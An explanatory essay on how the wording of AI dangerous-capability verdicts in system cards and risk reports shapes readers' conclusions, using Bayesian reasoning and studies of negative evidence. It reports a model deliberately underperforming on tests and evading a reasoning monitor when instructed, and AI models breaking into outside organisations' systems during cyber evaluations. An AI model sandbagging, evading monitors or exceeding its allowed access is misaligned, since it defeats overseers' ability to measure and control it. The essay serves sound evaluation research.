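# How the wording of dangerous-capability verdicts shapes what decision-makers conclude

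## What a dangerous-capability verdict is and who acts on it

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run them on new models before release, and outside laboratories and government institutes run more. Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. Some also publish a periodic risk report, in which they argue how large the risk from their models is. Both kinds of document contain verdicts, which are sentences that state what the tests show about a dangerous capability or the risk from it, for example that the model "does not cross" a threshold or that the developer "cannot rule out" that it does.

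OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for this testing, defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research. It fears that a model could coach untrained people to make a biological or chemical weapon, or find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Automated AI research does no damage directly, but it could speed up AI development until people can no longer spot and contain new risks in time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, though its September system card still used the levels described below.

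These tests measure what a model can do. Misalignment, a model's failure to behave as its developers intend, is a separate matter. The think tank CSIS distinguishes the two in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, noting that an obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user and a disobedient one can be harmless.

### What the tests measure

Test types differ mainly in realism and in the resources they need. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on the work of the research institute RAND, Wei (2025) ranked them so that each type is more realistic than the last and takes more money, time and expertise.

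Question sets are the lowest level of evidence for a dangerous-capability verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, includes a set of 322 virology questions. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The questions are hard enough that 36 virologists averaged only 22.1%.

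Agent tasks are higher up and give the model a goal, some tools and time to work. One cybersecurity set has 869 challenges, each built around a known software flaw that the model must turn into a working attack. To test AI research skills, OpenAI uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments that took its researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 78% on this test.

The most realistic and most expensive tests are uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not. Their results depend heavily on what the participants have to do. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34% in the other group, not 47%.)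 But a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage task. A verdict based only on the protocol study would sound much more alarming than one based on the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models released since.

### Thresholds, elicitation and detection rate

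A score means little until someone has decided how much ability is too much. Developers decide this by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which they must have stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' frameworks, describes the ideal threshold as an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches a certain level, then a measure of protection must reach a matching one.

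OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. It summarises High as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development.

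No test measures "meaningful help to a novice", so OpenAI tests troubleshooting as a stand-in, on the working hypothesis that novices get stuck on hands-on laboratory skill. It gives each test an indicative threshold, a score it chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level. The word "threshold" therefore refers both to a description of what a model could help someone do and to a percentage score on a test, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

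A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. They can give it more time, better tools, or a scaffold, software that lets it plan and act over many steps. They can also test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, but treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better method.

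Weak elicitation and stopping early both lower a test's detection rate, the probability that the test reveals a capability if the model has it. Suppose a model has a skill but succeeds in only one attempt out of ten. A single attempt will miss the skill 90% of the time. Ten independent attempts will reveal it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the test will still miss it about 35% of the time.

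The Astra card reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, set the model 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts also report that Astra broke into a widely used, hardened browser after they gave it the source code, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra took 29 hours to break a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to break the official release. Irregular's report of no observed success would therefore have settled little on its own about hardened targets in general. The two tests used different targets, so the contrast does not show that Irregular tested badly.

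A model could also lower the detection rate by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it got wrong on purpose. These results are not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

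### From a score to a release

Astra's biology results make it possible to follow a verdict from start to finish. OpenAI ran four tests for the High level:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
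| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra's unadjusted scores pass two of the four thresholds. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, because a refusal hides what the model knows, and this raises the total to three. OpenAI also suspects that the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols have become too easy to be informative, and may retire both. Without them, Astra would pass one out of two. OpenAI concluded from the "three out of four" result that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion. In a precautionary classification like this one, the developer treats a model as if it had reached a capability threshold because the developer cannot show that it has not. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four of the other tests, which were for the Critical level.

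So reaching a verdict takes judgment as well as test scores. Under the OpenAI framework, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior people at the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper testing, and the framework allows for "holistic judgment" about how good the evidence is. A separate Safeguards Report then covers how harm could occur, how well each protection works and what risk remains. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

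In Astra's case, the leadership found the safeguards sufficient and released the model. For biology, the safeguards are mainly trained refusals, automatic blocks and account bans. The executives who make the final decision act on two written judgements rather than directly on the test scores.

### Capability and risk

A capability verdict is about what a model can do, while a risk verdict is about how likely harm is once the model is in use. That likelihood also depends on who has access, what the safeguards stop, and what those people could have done without the model. As CSIS points out, the same model can create very different levels of risk depending on whether the user is a novice, a trained expert or a state laboratory.

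In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Fable went to the public with safeguards that send some queries to a weaker model. Mythos went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. A verdict on what the underlying model can do applies to both products, but risk has to be assessed separately for each.

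OpenAI gave Astra both kinds of verdict on the same day. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. These findings are compatible because the first describes the model's ability and the second describes the risk with safeguards in place. Readers will find the release reckless if they take "Critical" to describe risk, and will badly underrate the model if they take the finding about safeguards to describe its ability.

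Risk verdicts and capability verdicts can also appear side by side. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assessed overall alignment risk as "very low" and, in the next sentence, wrote that the model "does not cross" the threshold for automated AI research. A risk verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's capabilities. By September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published a month earlier, bases its assessment of misalignment on eight separate claims. One is about covert capabilities, several are about the models' dispositions, and others are about whether safeguards would limit the damage. If any of these claims weakens, the verdict may have to change.

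### Who reads a verdict

Company executives decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. A verdict can limit what they do with the model well before release. When OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, it also paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies' rulebooks often do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

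Regulators have to decide whether a company has kept to its own rules. These rules began as voluntary policies, but GovAI describes them in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements. When a duty depends on a threshold the company defined, the words "does not reach" can be enough to remove the duty.

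Legislators must decide the broader question of whether to write new rules at all, and they have little time for it. Wei estimates that a policymaker may have a minute for a one-page summary. Public summaries of verdicts are also short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists seven points, starting with the Critical rating in cybersecurity. It omits the High classification in biology, which readers have to open the full system card to find.

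Government testing institutes read developers' verdicts partly to decide what to check themselves, and then write their own verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute could not finish its tests on agent tasks, so it made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

Customers mostly experience a verdict through its consequences. An organisation that wants Mythos has to apply for it. OpenAI warned Astra's users that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A business building on the model has to decide whether it can accept those disruptions and what liability it might inherit.

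### Five families of phrasing

Most verdicts use one of five kinds of wording. Some kinds describe the tests, some the model, and some the world in which people use the model.

| Phrasing | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence" | Irregular observed "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets" by Astra | The tests: what the testers looked for and did not see |
| "Below threshold" | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 and automated AI research | The model, measured against a line the developer drew |
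| "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI on Astra's cyber ability in August 2026 | The tests: they do not exclude a given level of ability |
| "Risk is low" | Anthropic on catastrophic harm from misalignment | The world: the model, its safeguards and its users together |
| "Safe" | Anthropic on Fable 5, "made safe for general use" | The world, although it sounds like a property of the model |

Of these terms, "safe" is the easiest to misapply. Anthropic used the word for Fable 5 in the same announcement where it warned that the model's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. "No evidence" and "cannot rule out" both describe the tests, although they sound like opposites. When results are inconclusive, both can be true, and whoever writes the system card chooses which one to use.

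## What "no evidence of capability" tells a reader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released that September, says of cyberattacks, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This means that testers looked for the ability and did not see it. The model may still have it, and how likely that is depends heavily on the tests' detection rate.

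"No evidence" is also literally true of a model that nobody has tested. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses bear tracks to illustrate the difference between finding nothing and not looking. Not having seen tracks around a cabin is a reason to think no bear has come by only if someone has checked the snow.

### Bayes' rule for a negative result

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. For a negative test result it needs three numbers:

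- *p*, the probability before the test that the model has the capability
- *d*, the detection rate
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test signals the capability in a model that lacks it (for instance because the model memorised the answers)

The probability that the model has the capability despite the negative result is then

(1 − *d*)*p* / ((1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

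In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 300 have the capability (*p* = 30%), and the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test correctly comes back negative for 665 of the 700 models that lack the capability. If its detection rate is 90%, it also comes back negative for 30 of the 300 that have it, so about 4% of the 695 negative results are for capable models. If the detection rate is only 40%, the test misses 180 capable models, and they account for about 21% of the 845 negative results.

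Both sets of testers can truthfully write "we found no evidence of capability". But the model is five times as likely to be dangerous in the second case, and readers can't tell from that sentence which case applies.

The starting probability matters too. These figures keep the false-alarm rate at 5%:

| Probability before the test | After a negative result, 90% detection rate | After a negative result, 40% detection rate |
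|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 30% | 4% | 21% |
| 60% | 14% | 49% |

Two readers can agree about how good a test was and still disagree about whether the model has the capability, because they started with different estimates of how likely that was. The starting estimate should also rise over time. If each new model is more capable than the last, the same negative result on the same test becomes less reassuring each year.

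The false-alarm rate hardly matters when a test finds no evidence of capability, though it matters a great deal when a test comes back positive. In the first example, raising it from 5% to 20% moves the probability that the model has the capability from 4.3% to 5.1%. A reader of "no evidence" should ask about the detection rate instead.

### What zero successes leave open

Many capability tests consist of repeated attempts at a task, and "no evidence" often means that every attempt failed. The more attempts there were, the more this result rules out.

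If a model succeeds at a task with probability *r* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would therefore fail 30 attempts in a row about 5% of the time. The usual convention rules out only success rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so zero successes in 30 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit. To lower it to 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success.

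A low success rate can still be dangerous when attempts are easy to repeat. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all 30 attempts in a test about 21% of the time, so testers could easily miss the capability. An attacker who runs the model 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. This matters more for cyberattacks, where software can repeat an attempt overnight, than for laboratory work, where each failure uses up materials and takes weeks.

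The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes that the attempts are independent. Thirty attempts at one target with the same tools may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one attempt. The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test.

### The argument from ignorance

The argument from ignorance is the inference that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. The stock example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't."

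But "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has much the same form, and doctors rely on such reasoning every day. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, used Bayes' rule to argue that the textbook examples are weak because of their content, and that other arguments of the same form can be strong. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, explained that people find the ghost argument weak because they doubt that anyone could detect a ghost and already thought ghosts improbable. A drug trial is much better at detecting harm, since a toxic drug would probably have made somebody ill.

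The same account explains why a positive test result is usually more decisive than a negative one. Suppose a model is as likely to have a capability as not, and the test has a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A positive result then makes it 89% probable that the model has the capability, while a negative result makes it only 61% probable that it doesn't. Oaksford and Hahn argued that many clinical and psychological tests also have few false alarms and a fair number of misses.

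Oaksford and Hahn then tested whether ordinary people reason this way. Participants read invented dialogues in which one character tried to convince another, for example about whether a drug had side effects. The dialogues varied in whether the evidence was positive or negative, whether it came from one test or 50, and whether the listener's initial belief was weak or strong. All three factors affected participants' judgments in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and 50 tests more convincing than one.

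Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) conceded in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that the contrast between one test and 50 is hard to miss. So they ran a follow-up with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University and varied the source of the evidence instead. In a dialogue about privatising public transport, for instance, the evidence came from either a research body or street interviews on television. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from the more reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from the less reliable one 3.21. The gap between positive arguments, which averaged 4.53, and negative ones, which averaged 4.27, was far smaller.

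So people do adjust for the quality of a search when they know about it. This is encouraging for developers willing to describe their tests, and it suggests that the problem with a bare "no evidence" is missing information more than bad reasoning. But the experiment probably overstates how well readers would adjust on their own, because each participant rated every version of every dialogue, which made the differences between sources easy to notice. Someone reading a system card sees one sentence and has nothing to compare it with.

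### When silence counts as evidence

Finding nothing is most informative when the thing, if it existed, would have been in the place searched. If a railway timetable does not list Oxford, the train does not stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. Philosophers call this completeness epistemic closure, and it comes in degrees. Hahn and colleagues give the example of an office picnic where Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is worthless as evidence if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone else has, Smith is probably coming.

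An informed person's omissions can therefore count as evidence. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed 95 undergraduates a fictional application to study mathematics at university. Some read a reference from the applicant's maths teacher that said only that the applicant was punctual and tried to look smart. Their ratings of the applicant fell, although punctuality is a good thing. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met the applicant once a term. When the maths teacher first praised the applicant's mathematics at length, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.

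The explanation again uses Bayes' rule. Silence about mathematical talent counts against the applicant if the referee would be more likely to stay silent about a weak mathematician than about a strong one. This is true of a well-disposed teacher who knows the applicant's work, but not of a tutor who doesn't know it. Harris and colleagues asked the students to estimate how likely the referee would be to stay silent in each case. Of the 62 students who read only the faint praise, only four gave estimates that implied no drop in their rating. None of the four lowered it, but four people are too few to prove much.

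A developer has seen all the test results and would like to reassure people. If it had strong enough evidence for a rule-out, a finding that the model lacks the capability, it would probably say so. An experienced reader may therefore take "no evidence" as a hint that the developer could not support anything stronger. A newcomer, who doesn't know that stronger verdicts exist, may simply be reassured.

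The wording is not always a reliable hint. If a company's lawyers prefer "no evidence" however good the testing was, readers can't infer anything about the testing from that phrase. System cards also lack the settled form of university references, where everyone knows what a good one contains, so readers will often be unsure what a developer has left out.

### How trained people report negative results

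Scientists face a version of this problem whenever a study's result is statistically nonsignificant, meaning that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. Small studies often miss real effects because their statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) is low, so a nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect.

For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025), Murphy, Merz and colleagues read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimated that 76–85% of articles that discuss a nonsignificant result treat it as showing no effect. Only 4–8% explicitly raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect.

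The first figure is probably too high. When an article contained several relevant statements, the researchers picked the one that best revealed its authors' understanding, which was very often the mistaken one. Two coders working independently also agreed only 79% of the time on whether a statement was a misinterpretation. Even so, the error would have to be far rarer than they estimated to stop being a problem.

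Animal cognition researchers were more careful when drawing broader conclusions from nonsignificant results than when reporting what a study had found. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) examined 283 articles. In the abstracts, 18 of the 63 statements that drew a broader conclusion from a nonsignificant result (29%) flatly claimed that there was no effect. The other 45 hedged, typically with a word like "suggest". But when abstracts simply reported what a study had found, 174 of 278 statements (63%) said there was no effect, as did 37 of the 44 titles that mentioned a negative result.

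The two teams also disagreed about what counts as a mistake. Murphy and colleagues generally accepted "we did not find an effect" as correct, since it describes the search. Farrar and colleagues classed the same words, along with "we found no evidence of an effect", as claims that no effect exists. They accepted "we did not detect a difference" because "detect" implies a signal the study might have missed. If specialists classifying these sentences disagree about what "we did not find" means, a legislator can hardly be expected to know what a developer means by it.

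Much of this may be shorthand, with scientists writing "no effect" while understanding that they mean "no significant effect". Farrar and colleagues took this possibility seriously and left open how readers understand such phrases. Both studies examined what researchers wrote and did not test how audiences read it, so they are indirect evidence about readers of system cards. They do show that people trained in statistics, with the data at hand, can still write that an effect is absent when they have shown only that they did not find one.

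Doctors have to explain negative results to people without such training. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave 36 hospital doctors written cases and asked what they would tell a typical patient. In one case, a 30-year-old man with a sudden severe headache had had a normal CT scan within three hours. The worry was bleeding around the brain, which such a scan detects very well but not perfectly. Only 39% of the doctors mentioned the scan's sensitivity (its detection rate), and just one said outright that it was not 100%.

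Most of the others had reasons for leaving it out. Some did not want to frighten the patient or burden them with jargon, and some feared talk of false negatives would make the patient doubt them or ask for needless tests. But others thought openness would build trust and bring patients back sooner if they got worse.

In this case the omission probably did little harm. British guidance allows doctors to rule out a bleed with a scan done within six hours of the headache's onset, so the detection rate was high and somebody had measured it. Developers rarely have a comparable figure for a capability test, because they have no set of models already known to be dangerous to use as a check. The same omission is therefore riskier in a system card.

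### The "no indication" sentence for Claude Opus 5.5

The sentence about novel cyber ability comes directly after strong results. Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's restricted model, on every cyber evaluation in the card. Because of the model's capabilities, Anthropic also chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The finding covers only novel ability, so a reader who misses the word "novel" could conclude that testers saw no offensive ability at all, when they saw at least as much as in the strongest earlier models.

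The executive summary gives no detection rate for this finding and does not define "novel". Both omissions matter because not finding an ability is evidence of its absence only if the test gave the model a chance to show it. Challenges built around known software flaws could show that a model is a good attacker and still have a low detection rate for new kinds of attack, however many challenges there were. The high scores are also a reason to start with a higher probability that the model can produce novel attacks than for a weaker model.

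The same summary gives readers more specific evidence about biology. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 lacks what it calls CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making novel chemical or biological weapons. It cited the model's lack of improvement on several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The testers therefore saw the model fail at things that matter for the capability. Better elicitation might still overcome those failures, but they give critics something specific to dispute, which "no indication" does not.

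On automated AI research, Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". How strongly such findings support the determination also depends on the detection rate, because a weak test will produce consistent findings whether the determination is right or wrong. One of the outside testers was METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR (2026) described its evaluation as preliminary. Its capability testing used five tasks over ten business days of access to the model, and METR stated that it was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

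METR's description is more useful than the word "consistent" because readers can use it to guess roughly how much the testers could have missed. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR among the evaluators who tested the model before release. Someone who reads only the announcement could easily assume that METR also tested for cyberattack capability, but its evaluation focused on AI research.

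The summary also reports that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This covers only what had been found when the statement was written. Once a model is public, many more people will try to break its safeguards, with more time and more varied methods than any team of testers.

### What lowers the detection rate

Weak elicitation turns a good test into a poor one. Suppose a test catches 90% of capable models when testers draw out their full ability, but in half of cases the testers' tools are too crude to do so. The test then catches only 45% of capable models. With the earlier starting probability of 30%, a negative result leaves a 20% chance that the model is capable, instead of 4%.

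A model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose causes a worse problem, since more testing may not solve it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a capable model would do this, and that the test then detects the capability only 10% of the time. The overall detection rate falls from 90% to 74%, and the probability that a model has the capability despite a negative result rises from about 4% to over 10%. Extra tests help only with models that don't underperform on purpose. Even if those tests made no errors on such models, a one-in-five chance that a capable model hid its ability from all of them would leave the probability at about 8%.

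Stephens makes a version of this point with the bear example. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is no longer a reason to think no bear came. Walking around the cabin again won't help, but a way to catch the friend would. For AI models, that means a monitor that can recognise deliberate underperformance. The one OpenAI tried on GPT-6 Astra mostly failed once the model was told to evade it.

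No one knows how often models do this without instructions, and the one-in-five figure above is only an illustration. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* raises a related concern about misalignment, that training may suppress the evidence of worse problems. The absence of visible bad behaviour is less reassuring if the developer has trained those signs away.

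### When the inference is sound

Even so, a negative result can be evidence of absence. Stephens shows that an unsuccessful search must lower the probability that something exists, at least a little, whenever someone has really searched and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the thing existed. In such cases the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. People who dismiss negative results altogether usually cite it, as Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, did in 2002 when weapons inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens's point doesn't settle how far the probability falls, but after a strong search the drop can be very large. With a detection rate of 99%, the negative result in the first example would leave a probability of less than half a percent, and "we found no evidence" would understate that result.

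Anthropic's search of its own records for security incidents is an example of a stronger search, although it looked for past behaviour rather than a capability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that this selection had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

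Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is a check on the scan's detection rate, which a bare "no evidence" lacks. The check is modest because four is a small number, and a scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also designed the scan after it knew about these incidents, and all four happened in tests from the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot. Still, "no other cases" is much more believable after this search than it would have been after the one in July.

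## What "below threshold" tells a reader

In September 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", which Anthropic set for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. This is stronger than "no evidence", because it implies that testers measured something and compared it with a threshold. But readers can't tell from it how far below the threshold the model is, how accurate the measurement was, or why Anthropic put the threshold there.

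### How a score becomes a yes or no

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% on a test of 100 tasks, and a model solves 48, so the verdict is "below threshold". But the 100 tasks are only a sample, and the model's true success rate on all tasks of that kind is what matters. A model with a true rate of 52% would solve 48 or fewer of a given 100 about a quarter of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model's true success rate is above the 50% line. The simplest starting point is a flat prior, which treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. A true rate *r* would produce 48 successes and 52 failures with a probability proportional to *r*⁴⁸(1 − *r*)⁵². When each rate is weighted by this number, rates above 50% hold about 35% of the total weight, so the model has about a 35% chance of being above the line.

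| Result | Verdict | Chance that the true rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | Below | Less than 0.01% |
| 40 of 100 | Below | 2% |
| 48 of 100 | Below | 35% |
| 480 of 1,000 | Below | 10% |
| 52 of 100 | Above | 65% |

A model that solves 30 tasks and one that solves 48 are both called "below threshold", although the first is almost certainly below it and the second may well not be. A model that solves 52 gets the opposite verdict from the one that solves 48, although luck could easily account for the difference. To keep the chance of wrongly calling a model "below" under 5%, a developer would have to use the word only for models that solved 41 tasks or fewer.

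A flat prior also leaves out what people already know from earlier models. A reader who expected a success rate of about 55%, with the confidence that 40 earlier tasks would justify, should put the chance that the model is above the threshold at exactly one half.

### Errors that more tasks do not remove

A longer test reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't fix flaws in how testers run or score it. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test on which human experts average 22.1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, so their order reversed. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable because every score is far above the experts' average.

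Changes in a test's setup would matter for a score close to a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a long virology task for which Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. If that task is as sensitive to its setup as another test was, a routine software update could have moved the score to 0.80 or below.

Scoring rules can make a much bigger difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill. It later recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. If the threshold were between those two scores, the number of attempts allowed would determine the verdict.

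The same problem arises when the threshold is a rate. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed the decision, pointing out that METR had just estimated the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR's best guess is below 2, but much of the plausible range is above it. It is also not obvious that METR's figure and Anthropic's threshold measure the same kind of acceleration.

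### The CB-1 and CB-2 verdicts

Anthropic defines its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise needed to develop a novel weapon of this kind. A well-resourced team with such a model could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

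No percentage corresponds to "functionally substitute", so the verdict is a judgement about mixed evidence. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution. For CB-2, it asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Reviewers also found that the model rarely had new ideas and that some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses.

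Another exercise gave contrasting evidence. Five teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. That is close to what CB-2 describes, though five teams is a very small sample and defending a crop differs from building a weapon.

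In its executive summary, Anthropic adds that it holds its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". This is useful, but it could mean that the model is close to the threshold, that the tests are poor, or both. The more detailed determination later in the card lists the model's weaknesses but omits the phrase, so people quoting different sections could give different impressions of how sure Anthropic was.

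Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold but still gave it the same expanded restrictions on sensitive biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5. A reader who takes "below threshold" to mean that no special precautions are needed would misunderstand what Anthropic concluded.

Someone who reads only a run of identical verdicts can also miss steady progress. Anthropic placed Mythos 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 all below CB-2 between June and November 2026. In a planning exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Each verdict may well be right, since no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

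### The GPT-6.2 verdicts

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models released that November, Astra and the cheaper Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdicts in full:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Meets Critical | Meets Critical |
| Biological and chemical | Meets High | Meets High |
| AI self-improvement | Meets High | Does not reach High |

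Sol could be just below the threshold and Astra just above it, or the gap between them could be large. The wording is equally compatible with both, even though the last row makes the models look different in kind.

"Meets" doesn't show how far past the threshold a model is, either. Critical is OpenAI's top level, so a model that barely reaches it gets the same label as one far beyond it. In biology, "meets High" also implies "below Critical". Readers may focus on the alarming High rating and overlook OpenAI's reassuring judgement that the model is not Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident that they didn't.

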